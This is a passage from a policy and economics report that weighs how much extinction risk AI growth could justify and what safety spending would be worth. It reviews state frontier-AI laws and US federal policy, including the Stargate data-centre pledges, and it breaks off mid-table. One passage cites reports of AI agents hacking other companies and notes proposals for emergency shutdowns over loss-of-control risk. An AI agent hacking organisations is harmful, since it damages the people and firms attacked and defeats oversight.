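With risk aversion of 2, halving the death rate would justify a much larger extinction risk than infinite wealth would. Halving it doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and extra years don't lose value the way extra dollars do. Extinction also takes away years of life, so the gain and the loss are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units".

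This makes the official in Russell's satire, who approves a 25% extinction risk, less absurd than he sounds. He could defend his decision if he expected AI to deliver 10% growth and double the human lifespan. That is a lot to expect, and it is different from a promise of jobs and data centres.

Caring more about future generations can either lower or raise the acceptable extinction risk. If AI brings only wealth, it lowers the acceptable risk, because more is at stake. If AI also lengthens lives, giving the future enough weight raises the acceptable risk above 90%, because so many future people would live longer.

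That last figure is hard to believe, and it depends on Jones's acknowledged assumption that a 10% chance of human extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is much worse, because it also prevents everything that would have come afterwards. The models also leave out the option of waiting. Jones notes that delaying AI may be best while researchers can still make it safer. The case for accepting a large risk now weakens further if less dangerous AI could find many of the same cures.

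### Rivalry weakens the case for restraint

The analysis so far assumes that one decision-maker controls the whole risk, which no government does. Jones doesn't model rivalry, so the figures that follow extend his formula and are not his results.

Suppose AI development worldwide carries a 1% annual risk of extinction, and one country's stopping would lower the risk only to 0.7% because other countries would carry on. That country's δ is therefore 0.3%, and g/δ rises from 10 to 33. With risk aversion of 2, it should continue until consumption is 4.9 times today's level, which takes about 16 years instead of 4.5.

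The country's own programme adds less than 5% to the total risk over those years, about what it would have accepted if it were alone in the world. But if every country reasons this way, the full 1% annual risk continues for 16 years. The chance of extinction then reaches about 15%, more than three times what any of the governments would have chosen for the world, even though each made a defensible choice.

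Economists usually attribute this kind of failure to harm that falls on someone else. A country that burns coal gets the electricity, while most of the climate damage happens abroad. Extinction is different because it would kill all of a country's own citizens, so even a selfish government has a strong reason to prevent it. But the government doesn't fully control the risk, so if it holds back, it gives up the growth and removes only part of the danger.

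Investment makes this worse when a company that is refused permission would build the same data centre in a neighbouring country. Refusing then removes no risk, so by this arithmetic the government should always approve the project. An agreement that bound every country would restore the original calculation, because joining it would help to remove the whole 1% risk.

### What an honest government would spend on safety

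In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) later asked how much society should spend to make AI safer if it is coming anyway. He begins with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP through reduced economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and many experts put the risk from AI at least that high. He concedes that the analogy is limited and that nobody has shown 4% to be the right amount.

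The value of life gives a better starting point. If a life is worth $10 million, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person. How much of that to spend depends on how well the money works. In Jones's central case:

- AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction, at the end of a ten-year period.
- Safety spending could remove at most half of that risk.
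- A full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.

Society should then spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation counts only people already alive. Adding one future generation raises the spending to 29.5% of GDP.

The estimate of how much spending reduces the risk is largely a guess, and it is hard to imagine safety research absorbing a sixth of the economy. So Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

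Actual spending is far below the average, and Growiec and Prettner put it close to 0% of world GDP. They calculate that even on the very low risk estimates of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who doubts the danger, society should give up at least 10% of its consumption each year to avoid the risk. In a talk in May 2026, Jones said that $100 billion a year, about a third of 1% of American GDP, would be "easy to justify". That is roughly a seventh of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest in 2026.

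Safety spending helps test the claim that governments knowingly accept the risk. A government that had weighed the risk of extinction against the promised growth and decided to proceed would usually also spend heavily on safety. If it spends almost nothing, it probably either never weighed the two or believes that the risk is tiny or that the money would be wasted.

### The case for slower adoption

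Governments can also choose how quickly an economy takes up AI. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy whose sectors can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be disastrous. If disaster strikes, some sectors can't switch back. Nobody knows at first whether the disaster will happen, but each year without one is evidence that it won't.

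In their example, there is a 20% chance that the technology will cause a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average. If 20 years pass without a disaster, the estimated chance that one is still coming falls to about 8%. The best policy is to adopt the technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and to speed up adoption as confidence grows.

Acemoglu and Lensman's most surprising result is that a more productive technology should sometimes be adopted more slowly. If the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it raises growth to 3.8%, adoption should take almost 60. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future a larger part of the total benefit, so delaying adoption by a few years loses relatively little. The result holds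 only when the potential damage is large. If the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt the technology faster.

Without regulation, companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Governments could correct this by taxing each sector an amount equal to the expected damage that its companies ignore. If regulators don't know enough to set such taxes, they can bar the technology from the most dangerous sectors until it has a longer record of safe use.

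The model is a poor fit for extinction risk. It assumes that people survive the disaster and can then stop using the technology in at least some sectors. It also assumes that the danger comes from using AI widely, but a frontier system might be dangerous as soon as a company builds it. Finally, it assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed however few sectors use AI. If people learn mainly through use, they would learn less while waiting than the model assumes.

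Caution also has drawbacks. Gans (2024), who also studies how fast to adopt AI when its harms are uncertain, cites research on implants that found that patenting fell 35% after an extension of product liability became possible.

### How much growth to expect

Jones generously assumed that AI would bring 10% growth. Most economists expect far less. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites a 2024 forecast by Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his choices and calculated 0.7 points. Chui and colleagues at the consultancy McKinsey forecast in 2023 that AI and other automation could add 0.6 to 3.6 points to American growth between 2023 and 2040, and Acemoglu and Lensman use this forecast.

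Jones and Tonetti attribute the low numbers to "weak links", tasks that hold back everything else. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so even an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer. In another of Jones's calculations, reported in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), replacing all cognitive labour with AI raises GDP by 19% in total, spread over decades.

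If AI continues past patterns of automation, Jones and Tonetti expect growth of only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead starts to behave like the computer industry, they expect growth to reach 13% a year by 2040 and explode around 2060. Their numbers are preliminary, and they asked ChatGPT to judge which tasks machines had taken over in the past, a step they call "heroic".

Many people who work on AI think this is much too slow. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to weak links, which economists treat as a serious constraint. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than Jones does, and so predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026).

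None of these forecasters calculated how much extinction risk the growth they predict would justify, but Jones's single-bet model allows a rough estimate. The table assumes risk aversion of 2, no change in lifespans and normal growth of 2%.

| Forecast | Growth with AI | Largest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Jones and Tonetti, past patterns continue | 2.5% | 0.8% |
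| Aghion and Bunel | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| Chui and colleagues | 2.6–5.6% | 1.0–3.5% |
| Jones and Tonetti, whole economy like computers | 13% | 5.3% |
| Bayesian Investor | 30% | 6.3% |

These figures overstate the risk that the slower forecasts could justify, because they assume that the higher growth starts immediately and lasts forever. Even so, only the two fastest forecasts could justify a risk of 5%, the lower of the two median estimates in the survey of AI researchers, and none could justify 10%. A government that expects ordinary economic gains from AI and accepts those researchers' estimates shouldn't proceed for the sake of growth.

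Slow growth and low risk might go together. An AI too weak to transform the economy may also be too weak to kill everyone, and Jones made much the same point in 2023. Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, summarizing a talk on the weak-links research, suggests that a 75-year wait for explosive growth may give humanity time to deal with the danger. But Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that weak links can slow the benefits while speeding up the harm, because growth requires machines to take over nearly every task, while an attacker needs to break only one link, for example by using AI to hack a virology lab.

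### What the public would accept

Polls from 2025 suggest that most Americans would accept slower AI development in exchange for safety. In a Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted it developed as quickly as possible. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against developing superhuman AI before it is proven safe, 64% wanted to wait for that proof or never develop it, and 5% favoured fast development without regulation.

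Neither poll measures the trade-off in Jones's models. Respondents give up nothing by supporting safety rules in a poll, and people may want slower AI because they fear for their jobs or doubt that they would share in the growth. Pollsters could test the trade-off more closely by asking whether people would accept a 4% chance that everyone dies in return for a 57% rise in income.

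## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so the state has more to lose than any other if frontier AI companies leave. It has also tried hard to regulate them. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risks, after the industry campaigned against it. He signed a milder law, SB 53, in 2025. By November 2026 his administration was recommending a stronger shutdown power than the one in SB 1047.

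### SB 1047 and the warnings about leaving

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047 to cover AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models, get outside audits, and write plans to prevent catastrophes, such as a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would also have needed the ability to turn off models under their control. The state attorney general could have held them liable if a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

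*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation of this technology". It pointed out that the bill had no licensing regime and did not require companies to get a government agency's permission to train a model.

The industry lobbied intensely against SB 1047, according to Brice (2024) in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*. Google, Meta, OpenAI, startups and venture capitalists objected, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged a veto, arguing in part that AI is "foundational to America's economic growth" (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024).

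OpenAI and Anthropic both sent letters about the bill on 21 August 2024. OpenAI (2024) opposed it. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are national security matters, which the federal government should handle, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. He also wrote that the bill would threaten California's growth and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave. He quoted Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from the San Francisco Bay Area, who saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California".

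Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It thought companies like itself could bear the cost of complying. It agreed that national security might in theory be best left to the federal government, but doubted that Congress would act in time, because serious misuse of AI could be only one to three years away. Both companies are based in San Francisco and build similar products, so compliance costs alone are unlikely to explain their disagreement.

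Kwon predicted that other people would leave but did not say that OpenAI would. Meta came closer to a threat when it said the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development, as ThePrint reported. Wiener replied that moving would be pointless because the bill covered any company doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He objected mainly to how the bill decided which models to cover. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting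 and lacked an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

The first objection is a strange reason for a veto, because leaving large models unregulated makes nobody safer. If small models are also dangerous, the state should regulate them too.

Newsom noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warned against "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement", but he did not mention taxes, jobs or companies leaving. He plainly cared about the industry's success, though this is weaker evidence than a statement that he feared losing it. On the day of the veto, the Office of the Governor of California (2024) announced that he had signed 17 other AI bills in the past 30 days, on subjects such as deepfakes and watermarking. So he was willing to regulate AI, at least where the rules were less demanding for frontier developers.

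### The state budget

Newsom had a financial reason to care where AI companies' best-paid employees lived, even if none of the companies threatened him. Personal income tax supplies more than half of California's general fund, and the top 1% of earners usually pay around 40–50% of that tax. Technology companies pay many of their employees partly in shares, and the state taxes profits from selling shares as ordinary income, at rates of up to 13.3%. If Californians made $10 billion in profit by selling shares in AI companies, the state could collect up to about $1.3 billion. These figures don't show how much of the budget comes from the technology industry.

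California's corporate tax, by contrast, generally depends on the share of a company's sales made in the state, so a company saves little by moving its headquarters or incorporating elsewhere. Kwon's warning about engineers was therefore more serious for the state budget than Lofgren's warning about incorporation.

### Why SB 53 passed

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to study frontier AI, and they published their report in June 2025. Wiener then tailored a new bill, SB 53, to win the governor's support, according to Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025). Newsom signed it that September.

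SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The law also creates a system for reporting critical safety incidents to the state, protects whistleblowers, and sets civil penalties for companies that break the rules (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The fullest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, for whom that penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

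Wiener left SB 1047's shutdown requirement and its provisions on liability for harm out of SB 53. An early version of SB 53 kept the annual independent audits and would have sent the results to the attorney general. The final law dropped the audit requirement, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

Nolan (2025) reported in *California governor signs landmark AI safety law* that Anthropic had backed the bill, SB 53, and OpenAI had not endorsed it. Governor Newsom's signing ended a lobbying battle with OpenAI and Meta, according to GRIP's *AI companies to reveal safety protocols after Governor Newsom signs SB 53*. Newsom said the law would not hurt the state's AI industry, the Times of San Diego reported. He also promised to avoid duplicate rules if Congress adopted standards at least as strong, according to Axios' *Newsom signs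 major California AI bill* (2025).

SB 53 still selects models by the computing power used to train them, and companies by revenue. Newsom's main written objection to SB 1047 therefore also applies to SB 53, which he signed a year later. An imperfect threshold matters less when the duties are light, and the expert report may have reassured him. But the two bills differed most in how much they required of companies.

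### New York and Illinois

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores. That version barred companies from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

The technology industry lobbied against the bill, and Governor Kathy Hochul asked for changes. She signed it in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it the following year. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and replaced much of the text with wording from SB 53. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than SB 53's and added a state office to oversee developers. Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the version Hochul signed.

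Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, which largely copies California's law but adds yearly independent audits. From 2028, large developers must hire an auditor and provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs. The attorney general and the state's emergency agency can see the full reports, and companies must publish summaries. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. The audits check whether a company has complied with the law and followed its own safety plan, so a company with a weak plan could pass.

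| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | California | California | New York | Illinois |
| Main size threshold | $100m training cost | $500m revenue | $500m revenue | $500m revenue |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audit | Yes | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Ability to shut down models | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting critical incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | Similar to SB 53 |

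None of the three laws, some of which have yet to take effect, limits how powerful a model may be. In September 2026, their sponsors asked AI companies to negotiate a pact to slow development until safety research caught up. The sponsors say in the California State Senate's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* that such a pact would not replace government action. Still, the request shows that they did not expect their own laws to slow the companies.

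### California's auditors and the return of the shutdown switch

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about who may audit AI systems. AB 1405 creates a register of auditors and, from 2029, prohibits unregistered ones from checking whether an AI system's controls comply with state law. SB 813 lets the state recognise auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks as independent verification organisations.

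Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. SB 813 does give companies a reason to hire one, because an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI model. This is much weaker than the legal protection Ball proposed for companies that accept private oversight.

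OpenAI supported both bills and called on Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Amodei had already argued in June that the government should block the release of frontier models that fail safety tests. But the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, said that California would add to a patchwork of rules. The California Chamber of Commerce and other groups had objected to earlier audit proposals because there were hardly any qualified AI auditors. The new laws partly address that objection by creating a profession of AI auditors, which a later law could require companies to use.

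In the same month, Newsom signed California's SB 1119, which requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Children's safety gets far more public attention than the testing of frontier models, so Culpepper's theory of quiet politics would predict the difference in audit requirements.

Nine days after signing the two auditing laws, Newsom ordered officials to implement them faster and to study stronger rules. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI and cases of AI agents hacking other companies. It also says that regulation and economic growth are "fully compatible". One idea for study was a "kill switch". CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* points out that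 this resembles the shutdown requirement in SB 1047.

The resulting recommendations, published in November, include mandatory independent testing and limits on using AI to design more powerful AI. SB 1047 required companies to be able to shut down their models, and the recommendations would also let state officials order a shutdown in an emergency. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that an order would require compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. It would take effect at once, and the company could then challenge it in court.

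The panel also worried about auditors' independence. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The panel suggested that the state could assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose their own.

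These are only recommendations, which the legislature would have to pass into law. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign or veto any resulting bill. Newsom, who CalMatters notes is widely expected to run for president, can therefore take credit for a tough proposal without having to deal with the companies' reaction.

### Did any company leave?

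No frontier developer appears to have left California, New York or Illinois, or cancelled an investment there, because of these laws. In September 2026 Newsom said that 32 of the top 50 private AI companies were in California, the same number he gave in his 2024 veto message. This is weak evidence, because he may have repeated an old figure. OpenAI's later support for auditing laws is stronger evidence. In 2024 it warned that engineers would leave, but in 2026 it supported an audit requirement in Illinois and two auditing laws in California.

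In July 2024 Musk said he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and the social network X from California to Texas, calling a state law on gender identity in schools the final straw. But a month later, even though he also owned an AI company, xAI, he said that California should probably pass SB 1047, which opponents said would drive companies out of the state.

There were similar warnings that companies might withhold their models from New York. Bores said he saw no economic reason for them to do so, given the size of the state's economy.

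None of this fully tests the warnings about SB 1047, because the bill never took effect. A company is unlikely to move thousands of people to avoid publishing a safety plan, but it might to avoid large liabilities or a state official who could shut down its main product. The laws that passed show that light rules do not drive developers away. Illinois's audits will be a somewhat harder test, though a company cannot avoid them just by moving its offices.

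### Bad drafting, politics or fear of losing the industry

A simpler explanation of the veto is that SB 1047 was badly drafted. Even Anthropic, which leaned towards supporting the bill, thought the roles of the auditors and the state agency were ambiguous and that the attorney general could intervene too early. It also said supporters had taken too long to address unnecessary burdens on companies. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) found "substantial problems with the underlying construct" even after the amendments. On this reading, Newsom waited a year for expert advice and got a better law.

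The bill had real drafting problems, but they only partly explain Newsom's veto. Anthropic thought the remaining burdens were probably manageable, and the veto message focused on the size threshold, which SB 53 kept in a different form. Two years later, Newsom's administration recommended independent audits and a shutdown power, both of which had been in the bill he vetoed. By then the dangers were much more visible, and most of the leading companies were asking for regulation.

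The four tests give only modest support to the idea that investment decided the matter. On timing, no particular investment pledge seems to have come before the veto, because the companies and their employees were already in California. The recorded reasons express concern for innovation and pride in the industry, but not fear of losing it. On terms, no company is known to have made an investment conditional on the veto, which rules out an explicit deal but not structural power.

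Comparing the states gives the best evidence for structural power. Illinois, which is home to none of the leading frontier developers, passed mandatory audits, while California dropped them from SB 53. But Hochul weakened New York's RAISE Act after the industry lobbied her, even though New York has far fewer frontier developers to lose than California. Lobbying explains her decision better than a fear that AI companies would leave. Illinois also acted a year later, when both OpenAI and Anthropic supported audits, so timing may explain the difference better than location.

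California's government became more willing to regulate AI companies between 2024 and 2026, even though they had become worth far more to the state. If dependence on the industry had decided the state's policy, Newsom should have grown more cautious about regulation. Public alarm about AI agents hacking real organisations better explains the change, along with Newsom's rivalry with a president who prefers to let the companies regulate themselves.

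The bills' outcomes correlate more closely with company support than with the amount of money at stake. Every frontier safety law that these states enacted had the support of at least one leading developer by the time the governor signed it, and no state has yet enacted one against the united opposition of the companies it would regulate. SB 1047 failed despite Anthropic's cautious approval, with OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed. Some companies may have changed their minds because the danger grew, and others because the laws became less burdensome.

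## The Stargate announcement and United States federal policy in 2025

While California worked on SB 53, the federal government dropped the few duties it had placed on frontier developers. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump repealed Joe Biden's main executive order on AI. The next day he joined the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle at the White House as they announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on AI data centres. Trump had promised the repeal more than a year earlier, and work on the first Stargate site had begun in 2024, so the timing is weak evidence that the repeal was exchanged for the investment.

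### The repeal of Biden's order

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed in October 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government (Defense One, 2024). Its repeal in 2025 ended that requirement but didn't reduce officials' power to block a model, because the order had given them none.

At a rally in Iowa that December, Trump promised to cancel the order. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*, he presented this as a defence of free speech and promised to ban the use of AI to censor Americans. Republicans repeated the promise in their July 2024 platform, complaining that the order "hinders AI Innovation" (Fortune, 2024). Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment company SoftBank, made his first $100 billion pledge to Trump only in December 2024, a year after the rally.

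Political money may have mattered more than investment here. Fortune noted that JD Vance, Trump's running mate, had ties to Silicon Valley figures who wanted to limit AI regulation. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump in July 2024, citing Biden's AI policy as one reason. But their endorsement came seven months after the rally, so the promise may have attracted their support rather than resulted from it.

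Trump repealed the order along with many of Biden's other actions. The opening of the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) criticizes open borders and climate policy, but not AI. Three days later, Trump signed a second order calling for a new AI strategy. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025) justifies this order on the grounds that Biden's requirements would stifle innovation and threaten America's technological lead. It mentions no particular investment. Eric Gastfriend of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation told Fortune (2025) that agencies had frozen their work on Biden's policies by the time of the second order.

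### What Biden and Trump offered data-centre builders

Biden also supported building AI data centres. On 14 January 2025, six days before he left office, he told the Defense and Energy departments to each look for at least three sites on federal land. Companies would lease the land and have data centres running by the end of 2027 (*Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, Federal Register, 2025).

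The White House's *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership* (2025) lists the conditions Biden set for companies building AI data centers on federal sites: new clean power, prevailing wages, stronger laboratory security and evaluations of the models they developed there. At the Stargate event, a reporter asked Trump whether he would rescind this order as well. He said he wouldn't, but in July he replaced it with his own.

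| | Biden's order, January 2025 | Trump's order, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal land | Defense and Energy sites | Defense, Energy and Interior sites |
| Permits | Priority for projects on federal sites | Faster reviews and new exemptions for large projects |
| Financial help | Agencies to explore loan guarantees | Loans, loan guarantees, grants and tax incentives all possible |
| Electricity | Builders must add enough clean power | No clean-power condition |
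| Evaluation of AI models | Required for models developed on the sites | Not required |

Ballotpedia's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) reproduces text that puts the Commerce Department in charge of the financial support. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) adds that officials would promote building on polluted former industrial land. One way for a project to qualify was for its sponsor to commit at least $500 million, so the government was openly rewarding large investments.

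Biden's evaluation condition covered only models developed on federal sites, so it did not apply to companies that built on private land, as Stargate's developers did in Texas.

Trump's administration helped the companies in other ways that year. In April it exempted servers and chips from most of its new tariffs. A tax law in July let businesses deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they bought it, instead of spreading the deduction over several years. The law covers every industry, but few buy as much equipment as the AI industry does.

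### What Stargate's partners promised

Trump told reporters that Stargate would invest "at least" $500 billion and create over 100,000 jobs almost immediately. Son more cautiously promised to start deploying $100 billion at once, "with a goal of" $500 billion within four years, according to the transcript published by The Singju Post. The money was to come from SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. Musk, then one of Trump's advisers but also a competitor of OpenAI, wrote online that the investors didn't have the money.

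The executives gave Trump a great deal of credit. Son said they would not have decided on the project if Trump had lost the election. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said it would be "simply impossible" without Trump. He also said ten buildings were already under construction in Texas. The Christian Science Monitor's *What is Stargate, the $500 billion Trump-supported AI investment project?* points out that the project went back to 2024, when Biden was president.

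Trump offered no federal money that day, but he promised emergency declarations and said he would let data centres generate their own electricity. He said the government would make things "as easy as we can for them because other countries want them", reasoning that is close to Lindblom's theory.

His help was less important to the first site than Ellison suggested. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that the developer, Crusoe, applied to Texas for a permit to build a gas power plant five months before the White House event and received it six days later. A president also can't easily overrule a state agency that controls the land a project needs. In March 2026, New Mexico's land office blocked a gas pipeline to another Stargate site, according to Cleanview.

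### How much of the $500 billion has materialised

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey based partly on satellite images, found seven American sites in April 2026. Together they would use more than 9 gigawatts, roughly the peak demand of New York City. Only the site in Abilene, Texas, was running, and Epoch AI soon cut its estimate of the capacity there from 0.6 to 0.3 gigawatts.

| Site | Planned capacity (GW) | Latest known status |
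|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | Nearly complete in November 2026, according to Oracle |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Under construction; gas plant permitted in November 2026 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | Under construction; dispute over power in October 2026 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | Under construction; no computing power online in July 2026 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Foundation work in February 2026 |
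| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Foundation work in March 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 | Some land cleared by February 2026 |

The finished Abilene site would be worth roughly $33–60 billion, or about 7–12% of the promised $500 billion. The higher figure assumes $50 billion per gigawatt, since OpenAI equates $500 billion with 10 gigawatts. The lower figure assumes about $27 billion per gigawatt, based on Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (2026), which estimates a cost of $32.5 billion for the site in Milam County. Work at the other six sites would add to the total. Still, Son had spoken of deploying $100 billion immediately, and nearly two years later the only site close to completion is worth well under that.

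The financing also changed. OpenAI first considered building its own data centres but found that lenders would charge it too much, according to Longport's *A year after the White House press conference*. It was cheaper for a company with better credit, such as Oracle, to sign the lease and pass the capacity on to OpenAI. Data Center Frontier's *SoftBank, DigitalBridge, and Stargate* describes the largest such agreement, from July 2025, under which Oracle and OpenAI would develop 4.5 gigawatts of capacity. Oracle's borrowing therefore finances much of Stargate, and OpenAI is supposed to pay for it out of future revenue.

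In November 2026 Oracle raised $20 billion, half in shares and half in debt, and announced that its contract with OpenAI was fully funded (*Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*, from CNA). Oracle has an interest in reassuring its shareholders, and the funding includes credit from its suppliers. The funding also doesn't cover the sites where SoftBank is to own the chips.

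Lenders have been less confident about New Mexico. In October Oracle warned the site's developers that it would delay payments if power and permits came late. Investors were trading about $18 billion of the project's loans at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, according to Soha's *Siêu dự án trí tuệ nhân tạo Stargate*, a Vietnamese report that draws on Reuters and the Financial Times. Oracle says construction there is "moving quickly", according to Asianet Newsable's *BE Stock Adds 3% After Oracle Signals Project Jupiter 'Moving Quickly'*. Epoch AI expects the site to reach its planned size in late 2028 (*OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, 2026). Prospects are better in Shackelford County, where Texas has approved a 2.58-gigawatt gas plant for the site, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*.

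OpenAI has dropped a large expansion of Stargate's Abilene site to 2.1 gigawatts. An OpenAI executive said the company had put the extra capacity elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*. Microsoft then agreed to take the space. A government that wanted the data centers built lost nothing, which suggests that it cared more about the boom than about any one company's pledge.

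OpenAI has kept announcing new sites. In August 2026, it leased a 10-gigawatt data center campus from a SoftBank company, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). The lease covers more capacity than the seven earlier sites combined.

### Other pledges and the audits

Stargate was one of many pledges that executives made in Trump's company.

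| Date | Company | Pledge |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | SoftBank | $100bn over four years |
| January 2025 | DAMAC, a Dubai property developer | $20bn for data centres |
| January 2025 | Stargate | Up to $500bn over four years |
| March 2025 | TSMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker | $100bn for chip factories and research |
| August 2025 | Apple | $600bn over four years, including $500bn promised in February |
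| September 2025 | Meta | At least $600bn by 2028 |

Some of these sums overlap or include ordinary business costs. Trump counted SoftBank's first pledge separately from Stargate, although Son said Stargate followed when Trump asked him to double that pledge. Apple's total covers payments to suppliers, salaries and television production. At a White House dinner, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta gave his figure on camera, and an open microphone later picked up his remark to Trump that he hadn't been sure what number Trump wanted.

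At the Stargate event, Trump claimed that his administration had secured nearly $3 trillion of investment and would probably reach $6 trillion or $7 trillion by the end of the week. By October 2025 he was claiming $17 trillion. The White House's own list came to $8.8 trillion, and CNN found that even that included vague trade promises that were not investments in the United States. Bloomberg Economics later reviewed a $9.6 trillion version of the list and counted about $7 trillion as real investment pledges.

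Even the $7 trillion consists of promises rather than spending. Many of the pledges came from foreign governments that were negotiating over tariffs, including Gulf governments. They are evidence of what Trump wanted to announce, but weak evidence of how much new investment his policies produced.

### The AI Action Plan

Trump's second January order led to the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, which contains over 90 federal actions, according to Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). The actions fall under three headings: faster innovation, more infrastructure, and American leadership in AI abroad. The White House had asked for suggestions and received more than 10,000. The table compares the plan with what three frontier developers requested in March 2025.

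| Request | Who made it | Result in the plan |
|---|---|---|
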